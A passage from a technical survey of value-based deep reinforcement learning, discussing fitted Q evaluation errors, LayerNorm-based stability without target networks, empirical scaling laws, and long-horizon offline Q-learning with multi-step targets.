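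FQE could fail much more badly. For each task, Wang and colleagues ran it on the original data plus a million transitions from one of four weaker policies, which gave 24 combinations. The error exceeded 1,000 in nine of them. In 19, it was larger than the average difference in value between the two policies, so the estimate could not reliably show which was better. The errors were this large even with the regularisation strength that minimised them, which can't be chosen without the true values. On HalfCheetah, though, the error was well below the difference between the policies in all four cases.

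Part of this could be a failure of realizability, because the frozen features may represent the values poorly in states that only the other policies visit. A synthetic test rules out that explanation by using 100 random features, values exactly linear in them, deterministic transitions and noiseless rewards. With either 100 or 200 transitions, FQE's error still grew exponentially with the number of rounds. The linear theory predicts this unbounded divergence when the spectral radius exceeds 1, and the occupancy weights tested earlier are meant to prevent it.

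### Stability without a target network

Target networks slow learning, so several groups have tried to do without them. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) asked when a linear approximation to the deep Q-learning update is a contraction in the maximum norm. They used the answer to design an algorithm that trained stably on simulated robot tasks without a target network.

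A newer approach normalises the network's features. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) studies LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales a layer's outputs separately for each input. In their analysis, LayerNorm limits the length of the last layer's feature vector to at most about 1. If both states of the two-state counterexample had fixed feature vectors of length 1, instead of the features 1 and 2, TD with small steps would not diverge, whatever the vectors' directions and however the data were split between the states.

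In general, normalisation removes only part of the instability. Take a small change in the last layer's weights, and let $p$ and $q$ be the resulting changes in the current and next values. The off-policy part of the stability condition requires the average of $\gamma pq-p^2$ to be negative. Completing the square gives

$$\gamma pq-p^2\le\frac{\gamma^2}{4}\,q^2 ,$$

and normalisation bounds $q$ whatever the data distribution. A penalty on the squared weights of the last layer can then cancel the right-hand side. The other source of instability, the curvature of the network, shrinks as one over the square root of the width. Gallici and colleagues prove that TD with this penalty and decreasing step sizes converges if the network is wide enough. They assume bounded parameters and smooth activations, but neither completeness nor realizability.

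Convergence here does not mean accurate values. Suppose that a state with reward 1 always returns to itself, that $\gamma=0.9$, and that the activation after the normalisation leaves its input unchanged. The theorem then needs a penalty coefficient above $0.9^2/4=0.2025$. At that strength the estimate converges to about

$$\frac{1}{1-0.9+0.2025}\approx3.3 ,$$

although the true value is 10. Gallici and colleagues warn that a large penalty pulls the solution towards zero, and recommend using it sparingly. In their experiments, only Baird's counterexample needed it, and even there LayerNorm did most of the work.

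The theorem does not cover their practical algorithm, PQN, which uses LayerNorm but usually omits the penalty. PQN's targets also contain a maximum over actions, while the proof assumes that the next action is drawn from a fixed policy. PQN replaces the large replay buffer with fresh data from many copies of the environment running in parallel. On Atari, it reached Rainbow's median score about 50 times faster, though it used slightly more frames, and it matched or exceeded human scores in 40 of 57 games. On Craftax, an open-ended survival game, it scored 16 per cent of the maximum, against 15.3 per cent for PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method.

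Removing LayerNorm lowered scores on a ten-game Atari subset. Targets that mixed rewards over several steps did much better there than one-step targets, which fits the 2018 results on soft divergence. Adding a million-transition buffer left the final score unchanged but made training about six times slower. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) builds on PQN with a new network architecture for Atari. These scores and training speeds do not show how close the learned values are to $Q^*$.

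### Predictable scaling

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, tested whether small runs can predict large ones. They trained three actor-critic and Q-learning methods on 12 control tasks and varied $\sigma$, the number of gradient updates per new transition. The amount of data needed to reach a given return followed

$$D(\sigma)\approx D_{\min}+\Big(\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\Big)^{a},$$

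with $D_{\min}$, $\beta$ and $a$ fitted to the experiments. More updates thus save data, but only down to a minimum, and they usually cost more computation. Fits to cheaper runs also predicted the best settings for larger budgets.

This revises the earlier view that more updates per transition lead to rank collapse and worse policies. Rybkin and colleagues found that the best batch size and learning rate both fall as the number of updates per transition, $\sigma$, rises. If both stay constant, the extra updates cause overfitting and leave the network no longer able to fit new targets. The laws are empirical, and whether they have a theoretical basis is an open question. They describe the policy's return, which can be high even when the value estimates are inaccurate.

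Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, also varied network width, from 256 to 4,096 units. Larger batches lowered the temporal-difference error on the training data at every width, but often raised it on held-out transitions for networks of 256 or 512 units. Wider networks could use much larger batches before the held-out error rose. In supervised learning, by contrast, the largest useful batch depends mainly on the noise in the gradient and hardly on the size of the model.

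To find the cause, Fu and colleagues trained a second, passive network on the main network's targets, which it did not influence. Even a wide passive network had a high held-out error on targets from a narrow network, while a narrow passive network could fit targets from a wide network quite well. So most of the problem was in the targets rather than in the ability to fit them. This resembles the 2019 result on small problems, where large networks also did best. However, held-out temporal-difference error measures consistency, not value error.

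### Long horizons

Most of these scaling results come from learners that collect their own data and can try an overvalued action to see what happens. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested how much an offline learner improves with more data alone. They used four simulated robot tasks that require long sequences of actions, with datasets of up to a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual size. They tried three standard reinforcement learning methods and one standard imitation method. None solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely at the hardest, which involved moving cubes. Performance often levelled off far below full success. Using networks of up to 591 million parameters with the best-performing value-based method helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

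To check coverage, Park and colleagues showed that the same methods succeed on versions with fewer objects, using data from the same scripted behaviour. This is some evidence that coverage was adequate, but it is not conclusive, because each added object multiplies the number of configurations the data must cover.

Their "combination lock" is a cleaner test, with up to 4,096 states in a row and two actions. The correct action moves one state forward and the other returns to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1, without discounting, and the data cover all state-action pairs evenly. The experiment compared ordinary one-step DQN with a version whose targets add up 64 steps of reward before adding a value estimate. Both have the same $Q^*$ to learn. Their temporal-difference errors were similar, but one-step DQN had much larger value errors, which increased with distance from the goal. A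 larger network, a lower learning rate or a slower target network helped little or not at all.

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, explain this problem with the earlier identity for value error, by which the error at the start of a deterministic, undiscounted path is the sum of the Bellman errors along it. Poor coverage is not the cause, and the problem can occur even if the estimates do not diverge. If the Bellman errors behave like nearly independent noise, their sum grows as the square root of the number of steps $H$. With 4,096 steps and a typical error of 0.1, the sum is typically about 6.4. If every error had the same sign, it would be about 410.

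Longer targets have fewer links at which errors can enter, but they include the logged actions, which may be worse than the policy's own. Under the noise model, Xu and colleagues approximate the squared error at the start for $n$-step targets by

$$\frac Hn\,L_n+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^2H^2\bar A^2 ,$$

where $L_n$ is the mean squared temporal-difference error and $\bar A$ the average loss in value from each logged action. With $n=64$ and the same typical error of 0.1, the first term contributes only 0.8 to the error. But if each logged action is worse by just 0.01 on average, the second contributes about 40. Long targets therefore work well on near-optimal data and can be worse than one-step targets on mixed data.

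Park and colleagues found that multi-step targets often raised performance substantially on the robot tasks. Their method, SHARSA, also splits the policy into one part that chooses intermediate goals and another that reaches them. Only SHARSA and a variant of it achieved more than trivial success on all four tasks, but no method mastered all of them.

Newer methods are designed to keep the benefit of long targets without the bias. Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning extends a target through a logged action only if the current network's estimate for that action is at least as high as its estimate for the best of several actions sampled from a model of the data. Otherwise it uses the network's estimate at that point. In the tabular case, this rule is the limit of a family of corrections that leave $Q^\pi$ as the fixed point. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, whose errors can also make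 the comparison wrong. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the method had the lowest value error on the combination lock at every horizon tested, and it outperformed one-step and fixed multi-step targets on long robot tasks. Most of its targets were only one or a few steps long.

*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps the usual targets and adds a penalty. The optimal value of a state-action pair is at least the average of the reward over the next $n$ logged steps plus the optimal value at the end of them, and the method penalises estimates that violate this inequality. The method improved on both one-step and multi-step learning across several robot tasks. When transitions are random, however, a lucky segment can violate the inequality even if all the values are correct, so the penalty introduces a bias. The paper proves a bound on this bias that does not depend on the horizon. Xu and colleagues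 report better results than this method on the most demanding long tasks.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon by cutting trajectories into short segments can discard information needed to choose good actions. It also identifies cases where no algorithm can make this shortening safe.
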